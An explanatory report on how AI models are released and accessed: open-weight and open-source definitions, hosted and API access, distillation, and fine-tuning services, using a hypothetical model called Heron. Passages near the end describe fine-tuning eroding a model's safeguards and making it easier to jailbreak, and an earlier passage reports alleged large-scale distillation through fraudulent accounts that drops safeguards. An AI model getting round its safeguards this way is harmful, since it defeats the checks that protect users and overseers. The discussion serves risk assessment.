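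Hosts also differ in smaller ways that affect the text a model produces, such as the rule they use to pick the next fragment from the model's probabilities. A host may also *quantise* the weights, which means storing each number less precisely to save memory. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would shrink Heron's file from 16 gigabytes to 8 and could slightly change its answers.

A match on release day may not last either. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A downloaded copy of Heron would stay the same unless its owner changed it.

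Requiring the published weights to match the developer's hosted version would make the definition hard to apply, because outsiders cannot inspect what a company runs on its servers. It would also exclude models whose developers don't offer a hosted version. A developer should instead specify which hosted version, if any, used the published weights and on what date.

### Open-weight and open-source

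"Open-source AI" means more than public weights with a permissive licence. An open-source software release must include the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. To apply this principle to AI, the Open Source Initiative had to decide what someone would want in order to change a model. It brought in more than 100 participants from 27 countries, and its board approved the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. That version was still current in July 2026.

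The definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Developers must supply three things to make those freedoms practical:

- the parameters, under terms that the Initiative has approved
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under approved open-source licences
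- "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The last item does not require releasing the training data itself. If Alder trained Heron partly on patient records, it could withhold the records, but it would have to describe where they came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. It would also have to list all the public data it used and where to find it, along with any data that others could get from third parties, even for a fee.

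The Open Source Initiative's volunteers tested the definition on existing models. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. The Initiative calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify individual models.

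Critics object that a model can't be open source if its training data is secret. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that the data is the source code, because developers program a neural network by training it on data. A commenter on *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, a thread in the Initiative's forum, argued that if every running copy of the database program PostgreSQL vanished, they could rebuild it from the source code at once, but nobody outside the company could rebuild a model whose developer had withheld the data.

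The Open Source Initiative replies that even a model's creators struggle to reproduce it exactly, and that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily start from its data. Its volunteers judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data. It also points to legal obstacles to publishing data. A hospital may be allowed to train on records that it can't publish, and something in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The Initiative expects that open-source models would occupy a tiny niche if they all needed fully public data.

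Which side is right depends on the change someone wants to make. To give Heron a new writing style, a programmer needs the weights and some examples, and the original data would add little. To remove a set of pirated novels, she needs to know what was in the data, and then has to pay for another training run. A description of the data would help her only if it were accurate and complete, and she couldn't check that without seeing the data. The definition works much better for people who want to adapt a model than for people who want to audit how it was made.

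The Initiative has also described its own rule inconsistently. The definition requires a description of all the data, but no clause explicitly requires Alder to release data that it owns and could lawfully share. Yet *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that developers must share any data that people are free to copy and pass on, and lists "all legally shareable data" among the things needed to modify a system. The G7's "Open Source AI" label is clearer, because it lets developers withhold data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. When the Open Source Initiative welcomed that wording in 2026, it described it as more restrictive than its own definition, which suggests that the exception in version 1.0 is wider than the FAQ implies.

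Other free-software groups have not settled the question. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that supports open-source work inside organisations, summarise their positions. The Free Software Foundation would call an application trained on private medical data nonfree but thought using it might be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires public training data, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade. The slides also record the opposite complaint, that the definition demands too much. People have made thousands of new versions of Llama without its training code, and none of the top commercial releases meets the standard. According to LWN, a Linux news site, one person involved in drafting the definition told an audience that its implementation would change but its principles would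 not.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades releases in three classes instead of setting a single pass mark. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, it considers 17 components across a model's development, compared with five in the G7 scheme. Class III, "open model", covers the weights and architecture with basic documentation. Class II, "open tooling", adds code for training, testing and running the model, and Class I, "open science", adds the training data and other research material. A developer who publishes only weights and documentation under suitable licences would therefore qualify for Class III, the lowest class.

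The Linux Foundation's framework treats openness as a spectrum, but the Open Source AI Definition does not, although Tse and colleagues cite both as doing so. In the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, describes open source as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. Two models can both qualify under quite different licences, as Linux and BSD do among operating systems, but a model that misses even one requirement is not open source, and "open-weight" is often the accurate term for it.

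### Why publication works in one direction

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing risk from open-weight models. It exists because weights are easy to copy. Suppose 10,000 people download Heron on the first day, Alder then discovers a serious problem, and 9,999 of them delete the file when asked. The remaining person can upload it again, making Heron as available as before. By contrast, Alder can switch off its API without anyone's cooperation.

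Publishing a model's weights immediately removes most of the developer's control over it, including the ability to monitor its use and to correct a flaw for everyone. It also makes labelling unreliable, because someone running an image model at home can leave out the watermark or label that a host could attach. Tse and colleagues add that misuse can spread when one skilled person removes the safeguards and posts the modified model for many less skilled people to download. They expect the risk from the very largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

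The companies behind the Nvidia letter support open release, and several publish weights themselves, but they concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models they can adapt, and that relying on a few closed models creates its own points of failure. Tse and colleagues also see large benefits in openness, but they conclude that developers planning to release weights should act on warning signs at a lower level of capability, because many safety procedures assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model later. For example, if tests showed that a model had a modest ability to help with cyberattacks, Alder might add filters to its API, but the same result could be a reason not to publish the weights.

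Alder keeps some control after a release. It can decline to publish the next Heron, offer it under a different licence, or sue a company that breaks the terms of the current one. A released model can still become hard to find, even though the release is irreversible. Alder cannot delete every copy, but people may stop keeping them. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record when and where they downloaded a model and to keep a copy if they can, because a developer might update or remove the public file.

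### Releases and model families

All of this applies to particular sets of weights. People often describe whole families instead, as in "Llama is open" or "GPT is closed", and they are often wrong. The GPT family includes GPT-2, which anyone can download, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API, and GPT-OSS, which it released with public weights in August 2025. A policy for "GPT models" would have to treat them all alike, even though OpenAI can withdraw some of them and not others.

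Dunivin (2026) faced this problem in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, which searched 21 million scientific articles for the language models that researchers had used. Papers name models in many ways, from an exact version to a bare "GPT", and the study sorted these names into 98 families. If a paper identifies a release, the study classifies that release. If it names only the family, the study uses a default classification when the family's releases are consistent enough. A family that contains both downloadable and provider-controlled models stays "mixed" until a rule for the specific release or a documented decision about the paper resolves it, so a general mention of a mixed family does not automatically count as open-weight.

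Under these rules, Dunivin established how the developer provided the model for 62,448 of the 63,172 papers that used a single family, or about 99%. The defaults could introduce more error. The study describes Alibaba's Qwen as predominantly open-weight, but Alibaba has offered some Qwen models, such as Qwen2.5-Max, only as a hosted service. A paper that mentions only "Qwen" could have used either kind. In the first half of 2026, Qwen accounted for 3,544 of the 7,097 single-family papers that used an open-weight family, so even a modest error in this default would noticeably change the overall count.

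Dates can also cause errors. Dunivin classifies models by their availability at the end of the study period, so a model whose developer published the weights late would count as open-weight even in papers written while it was closed. Knowing which release researchers used also doesn't show how they accessed it. A scientist who sends questions to R1 through a company's API is using a model with public weights, but she doesn't have a copy, and the company can change the version she is testing.

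## Hosted and API access

With both hosted and API access, the model's weights stay on the host's machines, so those machines must process every request. With hosted access, a person makes requests through the host's application or website, while with API access, the user's own program sends them.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks the travel agency's chatbot whether she needs a visa for Vietnam. The agency's program sends Alder a request containing her question, the agency's instructions and the name of the model to use.

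Alder's servers first check the API key, a secret code that identifies the agency's account. They can refuse the request at this point if Alder has closed the account or the agency has used up its allowance. The key doesn't identify individual travellers, and thousands of them may share it. OpenAI therefore recommends that its customers attach a "safety identifier", a code for each end user, to their requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, this lets OpenAI block one person without cutting off the whole business.

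OpenAI checks requests to GPT-5 and sorts them by risk. A customer whose requests repeatedly score high gets error messages and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single identifier when it is highly confident of a violation. It cannot currently lift such a block, so a person it blocks by mistake cannot regain access under the same identifier.

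The host can also alter a request before the model receives it. For example, programs written for OpenAI's API can use Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, its servers then gather all the system instructions into one block at the start of the conversation and discard most unsupported settings without reporting an error.

Heron then runs on Alder's machines and produces a reply. It may refuse to answer because of how Alder trained it, which is different from a filter stopping the request. OpenAI's *Create a model response* defines a refusal by the model as a separate type of output from ordinary text, so a customer's program can tell the two apart.

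OpenAI may run further checks on the reply. It sometimes holds the reply back until they finish, and sends nothing if the reply fails. For some customers, it may instead send an error partway through, so the traveller could see her answer break off mid-sentence. The agency can also add its own filters, and OpenAI offers a free moderation service for this purpose. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* covers that service separately from the safeguards OpenAI applies itself.

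Most hosts also keep records of requests. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, replies and the results of its automatic checks. Approved customers can exclude their content from the logs. OpenAI can still check their requests as they arrive, but it generally can't read them later. It reserves the right to end this exclusion for a particular customer and model, for instance to investigate a severe risk, and it keeps suspected images of child sexual abuse for review even when the exclusion applies. Saying that a provider can see traffic may therefore mean that it can only check requests as they arrive, or that it can also search recent ones.

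Alder can't take back the reply after sending it. It can only stop answering future requests, by closing an account, retiring a model or ending a whole service. For example, OpenAI shut down its video generation API on 24 September 2026.

### Where an application ends and an API begins

Tools and safety checks do not clearly distinguish applications from APIs. Many chat applications search the web and write and run code. APIs offer tools as well, and OpenAI's customers can have a model search the web or their own files on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API together.

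API access differs from hosted access in that the host lets the user's own software call the model and use its output. Someone who asks a chat application to analyse a spreadsheet has hosted access. The request may set off a program, but it runs inside the host's application, and the user can't build a booking service on it. A travel agency whose software calls the model Heron has API access. The agency can let Heron request a flight search by returning the search details in a fixed format. The agency's program then runs the search on the agency's own system and sends the results back to Heron. The agency would have API access even if it never used this feature.

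Using a coding assistant is hosted access if a person gives it each task through the host's application, even if the assistant reads files and runs commands on the user's own computer. If the host also lets a script start the assistant every night with nobody present, that use is API access, whatever the product is called.

The travel agency has API access to Heron, while the traveller has access only to an application, the agency's chatbot, which Alder doesn't run. She can't change the agency's instructions or choose the model. A description of the arrangement should therefore specify whose access it refers to.

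What outsiders can learn about a model can depend on whether they use it through an application or an API. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a CSET study (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), describes researchers who wanted to know whether GPT-4 could help professional mathematicians. GPT-4 wasn't available to them through an API at the time, so they used the ChatGPT website. OpenAI gave no official information about which exact version they were using. The researchers also couldn't set the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, or find out what value OpenAI had chosen.

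### What an API may expose besides text

Some APIs can return *token probabilities*. OpenAI's can report the logarithm of the probability of each token, or fragment of text, in a reply, along with those of the most probable alternatives. Adding the logarithms for all the tokens in a reply gives the logarithm of the whole reply's probability. Because the API reports only the most probable alternatives, it doesn't provide the full set of probabilities that Michaelov and colleagues require of an open-weight model.

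OpenAI also sells *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists, so the travel agency could use embeddings to find earlier questions that resemble a new one. An embedding usually comes from a separate model built for the purpose, so it reveals little about how the chat model works.

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and hosts tend to restrict access to it. OpenAI's API can return a summary of the reasoning, and can also return the reasoning itself in encrypted form, which a customer's program can send back with the next request but can't read. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the reasoning text by default and provides a summary to customers who ask for one.

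API customers can usually write the system prompt. In OpenAI's format, instructions from the customer's program take precedence over those from the end user, so a travel agency can keep its chatbot on the subject of travel. The host can still add its own instructions.

A host may let customers *pin* a version, which means requesting one fixed release of a model instead of whichever is current. OpenAI lists many models under dated names, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. Pinning protects an experiment from unannounced updates, but the host can still retire the version.

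### Two services with the same label

Anthropic's compatibility layer illustrates the variation. It lets a program written for OpenAI's API call Claude once a programmer changes the web address, the key and the model's name. The table compares what the program can do before and after the change.

| Feature | OpenAI's API | Claude through the compatibility layer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Available on request | Not available; the setting has no effect |
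| The model's reasoning | Summary or encrypted text | Not available |
| System instructions | Anywhere in the conversation | One block at the start |
| Audio input | Accepted | Removed from the request |

The layer reports few errors, so the program would appear to work. But a researcher measuring how sure each model is of its answers would get probabilities from OpenAI and none from Claude. The seed, a setting that makes a model's random choices more repeatable, would also stop working. Both services count as API access under every published definition.

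The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which describes the layer as a way to test its models, not as a long-term solution. Anthropic directs serious users to its own API, which offers reasoning summaries and can guarantee that outputs follow a fixed format. But that API adds a third set of operations under the same label.

Data retention can vary between functions even within a single company's API. OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring logs for its audio transcription function, but keeps them for up to 30 days for most others. When a customer approved for zero data retention uses the standard chat function, OpenAI doesn't store the conversation, with some exceptions. When the same customer uses the function for running agents, OpenAI may store data until the customer deletes it.

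A paper that relies on API access should therefore list the functions and settings its authors used, along with the version and the date.

### What researchers can do without the weights

Miller and colleagues reviewed published papers to see how often researchers used open-weight models in ways that required the weights. They chose eight model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, mostly for their popularity and performance on Hugging Face. They searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named one of these families in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family. That gave 557 papers, or 516 without duplicates. In 258 of them (242 without duplicates), researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights.

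For comparison, the team reviewed 195 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3 and found 129 that had used one of these models. All 129 involved prompting (giving a model inputs and studying its outputs), and none involved fine-tuning. A separate search found eight papers that involved fine-tuning GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API.

Researchers who had the weights did much more varied work. Of the papers that required weights, 67% involved fine-tuning, 27% examined a model's internal workings and 27% compressed a model to make it cheaper to run. Fewer continued a model's general training, merged models, changed their design or tested them on particular hardware, such as phones. Miller and colleagues derived eight kinds of use from these findings and concluded that five require the weights, that fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings mostly do, and that prompting does not.

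The study deliberately excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model, so all 258 papers needed weights by construction. These percentages therefore don't measure the share of all research that needs weights. The study is good evidence about which kinds of work depend on weights, but weak evidence about how often researchers need to do that work. It also covers papers only up to 2024, and OpenAI has since added new fine-tuning methods to its API.

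Researchers can do a good deal with prompting alone. Miller and colleagues describe one team that compared the programming ability of 26 models, open and closed. Another tested 15 models that can process images on 346 images and 1,129 questions, and found that simple changes such as flipping a picture easily misled them. A third team measured how confident closed models were in their answers by asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the replies. Its method did not perform significantly worse than methods with full access to a model's internals, though the team wrote that more access would have helped.

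API users also don't need expensive hardware. According to Miller and colleagues, the most capable models have been closed since GPT-2, so anyone studying the behaviour of the strongest systems may have no alternative to an API. But researchers who use one depend on a company that can change the terms, as OpenAI did twice with its fine-tuning API while the study was under way.

Most of these restrictions are developers' choices. Miller and colleagues note that an API could in principle let researchers see and control much more of a model, and they attribute the current limits to concerns over intellectual property, competition and revenue. If Alder let outside scientists observe Heron's internal calculations through an API, the scientists could do much of the examination that now requires the weights, while Alder kept custody of them. The definition of API access should therefore not treat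 the inability to look inside a model as essential.

### When capability leaves and the weights stay

One of the closed-model projects in the CSET study used GPT-4 to assess other models' answers, collecting more than a million ratings and comments as training data. This is a form of *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The second model has its own weights, not a copy of the first model's, and may differ in size and design. Training on the first model's outputs may still make it better at tasks such as writing code.

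In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. By its account, they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

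These are one company's allegations against its competitors. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from account and network data, in some cases with support from other companies. It described this evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also used the post to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. A count of exchanges doesn't measure how much anyone's model improved. Anthropic claims the rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on American models, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

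Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate and widely used, for example by developers who distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

The companies that signed the Nvidia letter of July 2026 instead defended distillation as a common way to improve, evaluate and validate models, and as part of a tradition of building on existing technology. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but wanted specific legal and commercial remedies rather than broad restrictions on the technique. Several of them, like Anthropic, have a commercial interest in whether distillation is restricted.

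Both sides accept ordinary distillation and object to some ways of obtaining the outputs, but the letter leaves open what counts as unlawful. Using thousands of fake accounts is easy to condemn. A harder case is a start-up that opens one account in its own name, pays for every request and trains a small model on Heron's replies, although Alder's terms forbid it. The start-up has broken a contract, but it is much less clear whether it has misappropriated anything.

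Distillation limits the control that API access gives a host. After the start-up has distilled Heron, Alder still has sole custody of Heron's weights and can close the start-up's account, but it can't withdraw what the new model has learned. If the start-up then publishes the new model's weights, that capability is as hard to recall as any other open-weight release. Anthropic adds that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible because the new developer decides what else to train for. The definition of API access still holds for the weights, but someone assessing risk should not assume that all of a model's capabilities stay on the host's servers too.

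A host can respond to distillation by returning less information. Anthropic is developing safeguards meant to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Kembery and colleagues had already warned that releasing a model's internal reasoning might make it easier for others to enhance the model or get around its safeguards. But outside researchers also want reasoning and token probabilities from an API. If Alder removed them to hinder the start-up, a hospital checking Heron's confidence in a diagnosis would lose them too.

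## Fine-tuning services

In a fine-tuning service, unlike in distillation, the host does the training, starting from weights it already holds. The customer supplies data or feedback and can then use a version of the model adapted to it.

### One job from start to finish

The hospital first collects examples of patient notes with good summaries. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. The hospital keeps some back for testing. At this stage only the hospital has the data, and only Alder has Heron's weights.

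Uploading the examples gives Alder a copy of them. The hospital gets back a file identifier. When it orders the job, it gives this identifier and names the base model, which can be Heron or a version the hospital fine-tuned earlier. The host may then screen the data. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes an automatic screen that runs when the customer starts a job, and says that a file that has already passed can go through again without delay.

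Alder then runs the training on its machines. In a worked example from OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer teaches GPT-4.1 nano to look up the weather with a tool. The training file contains ten questions about American cities, the model goes through it ten times, and the job takes about 15 minutes. OpenAI saves a usable version after each pass and keeps the last three, because a model that trains for too long may memorise its examples instead of learning from them.

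Both OpenAI and the hospital can test the fine-tuned model. OpenAI checks fine-tuned models for 13 categories of harmful output, such as threats and instructions for self-harm, and blocks a model that fails too often in any category. These checks would not catch a summary that leaves out a patient's allergy, so the hospital has to look for that itself, using the examples it kept out of training.

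If the new version passes, the hospital can call it through the API, while Alder keeps both sets of weights and its copy of the examples. OpenAI keeps training data until the customer deletes the files, according to a clause from its privacy terms that ConductAtlas reproduces.

The host and the developer can also be different companies. Microsoft fine-tunes OpenAI's models on its own cloud service, Foundry, and promises that training data is not available to OpenAI. However, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a cheaper option under which the company copies data and weights to whichever region has room to do the training.

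Customers often get exclusive use of a fine-tuned model, but this does not mean they hold a copy of it. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* stated in 2024 that a customer of one of its fine-tuning services had exclusive use of the resulting model and could delete it at any time, but could not download it.

### What the customer supplies

Many customers can adapt a model's behaviour without training it. They can write better instructions or use *retrieval*, in which a program searches the customer's documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes the model as processing this longer prompt in the usual way. Neither method changes the model's weights.

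The API of OpenAI names three fine-tuning methods, all of which change the weights. They differ in what the customer has to provide.

| Method | What the customer supplies | What the host does with it | Weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions, perhaps with a few examples | Runs the model on them with each request | No |
| Retrieval | A collection of documents | Finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt | No |
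| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts, each with a good reply | Trains the model to produce similar replies | Yes |
| Preference fine-tuning | Prompts, each with a better and a worse reply | Trains the model to favour the better reply | Yes |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Prompts and a way to score replies | Has the model write several replies, scores them and trains it towards the high-scoring ones | Yes |

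The difference between retrieval and fine-tuning matters when information changes. If the hospital replaces a drug guideline in its document store, the next request can use the new one. If it had fine-tuned Heron on the old guideline, it would have to run another fine-tuning job, and the adapted weights might retain some of the old text even after the hospital deleted its training file.

Preference fine-tuning suits cases where doctors find it easier to choose between two summaries than to write a perfect one. The usual technique is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Microsoft explains that DPO trains on the choices directly, whereas an older approach first needed a separate model to predict which replies people would prefer.

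Reinforcement fine-tuning needs a *grader*, a program that gives each reply a score. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with a verdict and an explanation. Half the score depends on whether the verdict exactly matches the right one. The other half comes from a second model, which rates the explanation from 0 to 1. A reply with the right verdict and an explanation rated 0.5 scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

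Reinforcement fine-tuning has stricter requirements than the other methods. OpenAI warns that it can't help a model that never succeeds at a task, because there are no good replies to reinforce. It also works badly when a lucky guess can earn a high score, since the training then rewards faulty reasoning. The grader defines which replies are good, so a host that screens only the prompts will miss much of what the customer is training the model to do.

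### The arithmetic of a small add-on

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model, but Microsoft uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA trains two thin matrices: B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and k columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so the program can add the two:

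W′ = W + BA

B contains d × r numbers and A contains r × k, so the add-on has r(d + k) numbers in total. If d and k are both 8,192, W has 67,108,864 numbers. With r = 16, the add-on has 16 × 16,384 = 262,144, or about 0.4% as many. At two bytes per number, W takes up 134 megabytes and the add-on about half a megabyte.

The number r is the *rank*. Every column of BA is a mixture of the same r columns, so a low rank limits the kinds of change that training can make. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but makes the add-on larger. At r = 4,096, the add-on in this example would be as big as W itself. Customers normally use much lower ranks, and an introductory example in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* has a rank of 32. LoRA approximates the change to the original matrix and leaves the original as it was, so Microsoft's description of LoRA as approximating the original matrix with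 a lower-rank one is misleading.

The savings explain why a host can keep a separate version for every customer. If the 0.4% ratio held across all of Heron's 16-gigabyte file, each add-on would take up about 60 megabytes. Alder could serve a thousand customers from one copy of Heron and about 60 gigabytes of add-ons, while a thousand full copies would need 16,000 gigabytes.

### Services that leave the training to the customer

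Customers of OpenAI's and Microsoft's fine-tuning services upload a file, choose a method and wait for the fine-tuned model. The AI company Thinking Machines sells a lower-level service called Tinker. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as an API for fine-tuning open-weight models, with Thinking Machines managing the chips and scheduling.

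A Tinker customer writes the training program and can run it on a laptop. According to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, this program specifies the data, the settings for updating the weights and the *loss function*, a formula that measures how wrong the model is. The program sends instructions to Tinker's servers, which do the heavy computing. One instruction tells the servers to calculate how the add-on's weights should change to reduce the error on a batch of data, and another tells them to make the change. Others tell them to save the weights or produce text from the current version. A managed service might offer the hospital a choice of three training methods, while on Tinker the hospital could also write its own.

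Tinker customers can also export the weights they train. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to do this and then use the weights as an add-on to the base model or merge the two into a single model. Customers can share a saved version with other Tinker users, upload it to Hugging Face, or have another company run it. Sail Research's *Tinker* describes one service that runs these models.

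Thinking Machines gives up little by allowing this, because the base models are public, including its own model, Inkling. According to Product Hunt's *Tinker*, people can either fine-tune Inkling on Tinker or download it under a permissive licence. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, so at two bytes each the file would be nearly two terabytes. A hospital might well pay for the service even though the weights are free.

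The two designs give the host different chances to catch problems. A managed host has the whole training file before training starts, and can test the finished model before the customer uses it. On a service like Tinker, data arrives in batches while the customer's program runs. The host could check each batch, but testing the model before serving it would not affect a customer who exports the weights and runs them elsewhere.

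### Whether an add-on counts as weights

Suppose Alder let the hospital download its add-on but not Heron. The file contains numbers learned in training, so in a literal sense the hospital has received weights. But it can't run them without Heron, because the add-on only describes changes to Heron's matrices. Adding it to another model of the same size would probably produce nonsense.

The hospital has received a component but not a usable copy of the adapted model, so it doesn't have custody of the model, and Alder can still switch it off.

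If Heron's weights were public, the hospital could combine the same 60-megabyte add-on with a downloaded copy of Heron and run the result wherever it liked. Tinker's customers can do this. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* describes an archive that contains only the LoRA weights and their settings, and anyone who has it can get the base model separately. The hospital's add-on would also become usable on its own computers if someone later leaked Heron's weights, even if Alder never chose to release them.

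Alder could not offer a merged version on the same terms. Merging replaces W with W + BA, which yields a complete working model. A customer who also had the add-on could subtract BA and recover the original Heron, apart from rounding error. A host that wants to keep its base model private can therefore hand over the add-on alone but not the merged weights.

An add-on can reveal information even when nobody can run it. Its dimensions show the size of the matrices it modifies, which Alder may regard as a trade secret. The add-on may also retain traces of the patient notes, so the hospital should protect it as carefully as the notes.

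### Which closed models customers can fine-tune

Customers can fine-tune fewer closed models than the phrase "fine-tuning API" suggests, and OpenAI will soon offer none. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and customers went on to train hundreds of thousands of models. It began closing the service in May 2026, first to new customers and then, in July, to those who had not recently used a fine-tuned model. OpenAI says the remaining customers can start fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

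The table below lists the closed models that customers could fine-tune through four hosts. The entries for Google and Amazon come from a comparison of eight AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and may be out of date.

| Host | Closed models | Methods | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano; o4-mini | Supervised for GPT-4.1 models; reinforcement for o4-mini | June 2026, existing customers only |
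| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families; o4-mini; GPT-5 | Supervised, and preference for most, on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; reinforcement for o4-mini and GPT-5 | May 2026, with GPT-5 limited to selected customers |
| Google | Several Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, including 2.5 Pro | Supervised | Late 2025 |
| Amazon | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | Late 2025 |

Even this list overstates what OpenAI still offers. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* includes fine-tuned versions of o4-mini among the models to be shut down in 2026. After OpenAI's announcement, the software vendor Tessl wrote that customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google and Claude through Amazon, but it did not say which versions.

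GPT-5 is a borderline case for the fine-tuning level on Bengio and colleagues' ladder. OpenAI announced a private test of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 in October 2025 (youngju.dev, 2026), but in June 2026 its own guide still listed o4-mini as the only model that supported the method. By then, Microsoft had moved GPT-5 from a private preview to "gated GA", or general availability with restricted access (Microsoft, 2026). So some customers could fine-tune GPT-5 with this one method, mainly through Microsoft rather than OpenAI, but most API users could only send it prompts. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5 and any fine-tuned versions from its own API on 11 December 2026.

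An adapted version usually lasts only as long as its host chooses to support the base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes it on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity. By contrast, a Microsoft employee's February 2026 post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), offered existing customers more time to fine-tune those two models. A customer who loses an adapted version can reuse its training examples on another model, but has to pay for the new job and test the result again.

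Developers sometimes offer fine-tuning for their strongest models as well as weaker ones. Customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Future of Life Institute chose to represent Google's best work, while its weights stayed private. The institute described Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could also fine-tune, as older and smaller than Anthropic's other models at the time.

### Safeguards after fine-tuning

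Fine-tuning might make Heron less safe even if the hospital doesn't intend it to. Tse and colleagues list this among the accident risks of open-weight models. They report that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safeguards, and conclude that a model may not keep its original alignment after customisation. One plausible reason is that Heron's refusals depend on the same weights as its other behaviour, and training on patient notes doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse.

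Tse and colleagues published their framework in 2026, but they base this point on earlier research and don't estimate how large the effect is in current models. NTIA reported in 2024 that users had bypassed the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning, but this finding concerned an older generation of models. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning* also warned that fine-tuned models may be easier to jailbreak. Together, these sources provide good evidence that the problem is real, but much less evidence about how often it persists despite the checks that hosts now run.

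OpenAI tests the finished model as well as checking the training data, which suggests that it takes seriously the possibility that clean data can still produce an unsafe model. The test compares the model with a fixed threshold in each category, so a fine-tuned version could behave worse than its base model and still pass. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations.

A host can refuse to serve a fine-tuned model that fails its checks, but a developer that has published a model's weights would need *tamper-resistant* safeguards, which survive further training by someone else. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies and found that seven had released the weights of at least one model. It recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards for any of those releases. The eighth company, Anthropic, had released no weights. The institute noted safety mitigations for the fine-tuning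 of Claude and Gemini. It noted none for OpenAI's service, although OpenAI describes running checks of its own.

### A separate mode or a permitted operation

There is a good case for treating a fine-tuning service as a separate deployment mode, as Bengio and colleagues do. Ordinary API customers all use the same model, so one safety test can cover them all, but each fine-tuning customer gets a new model that earlier tests could not have covered. That model may have weaker safeguards than the base model and may also be more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including refining models for specific tasks. A risk assessor who records only "API access" will miss these differences. Unlike ordinary API access, the service also involves a stored training file and a set of weights reserved for one customer.

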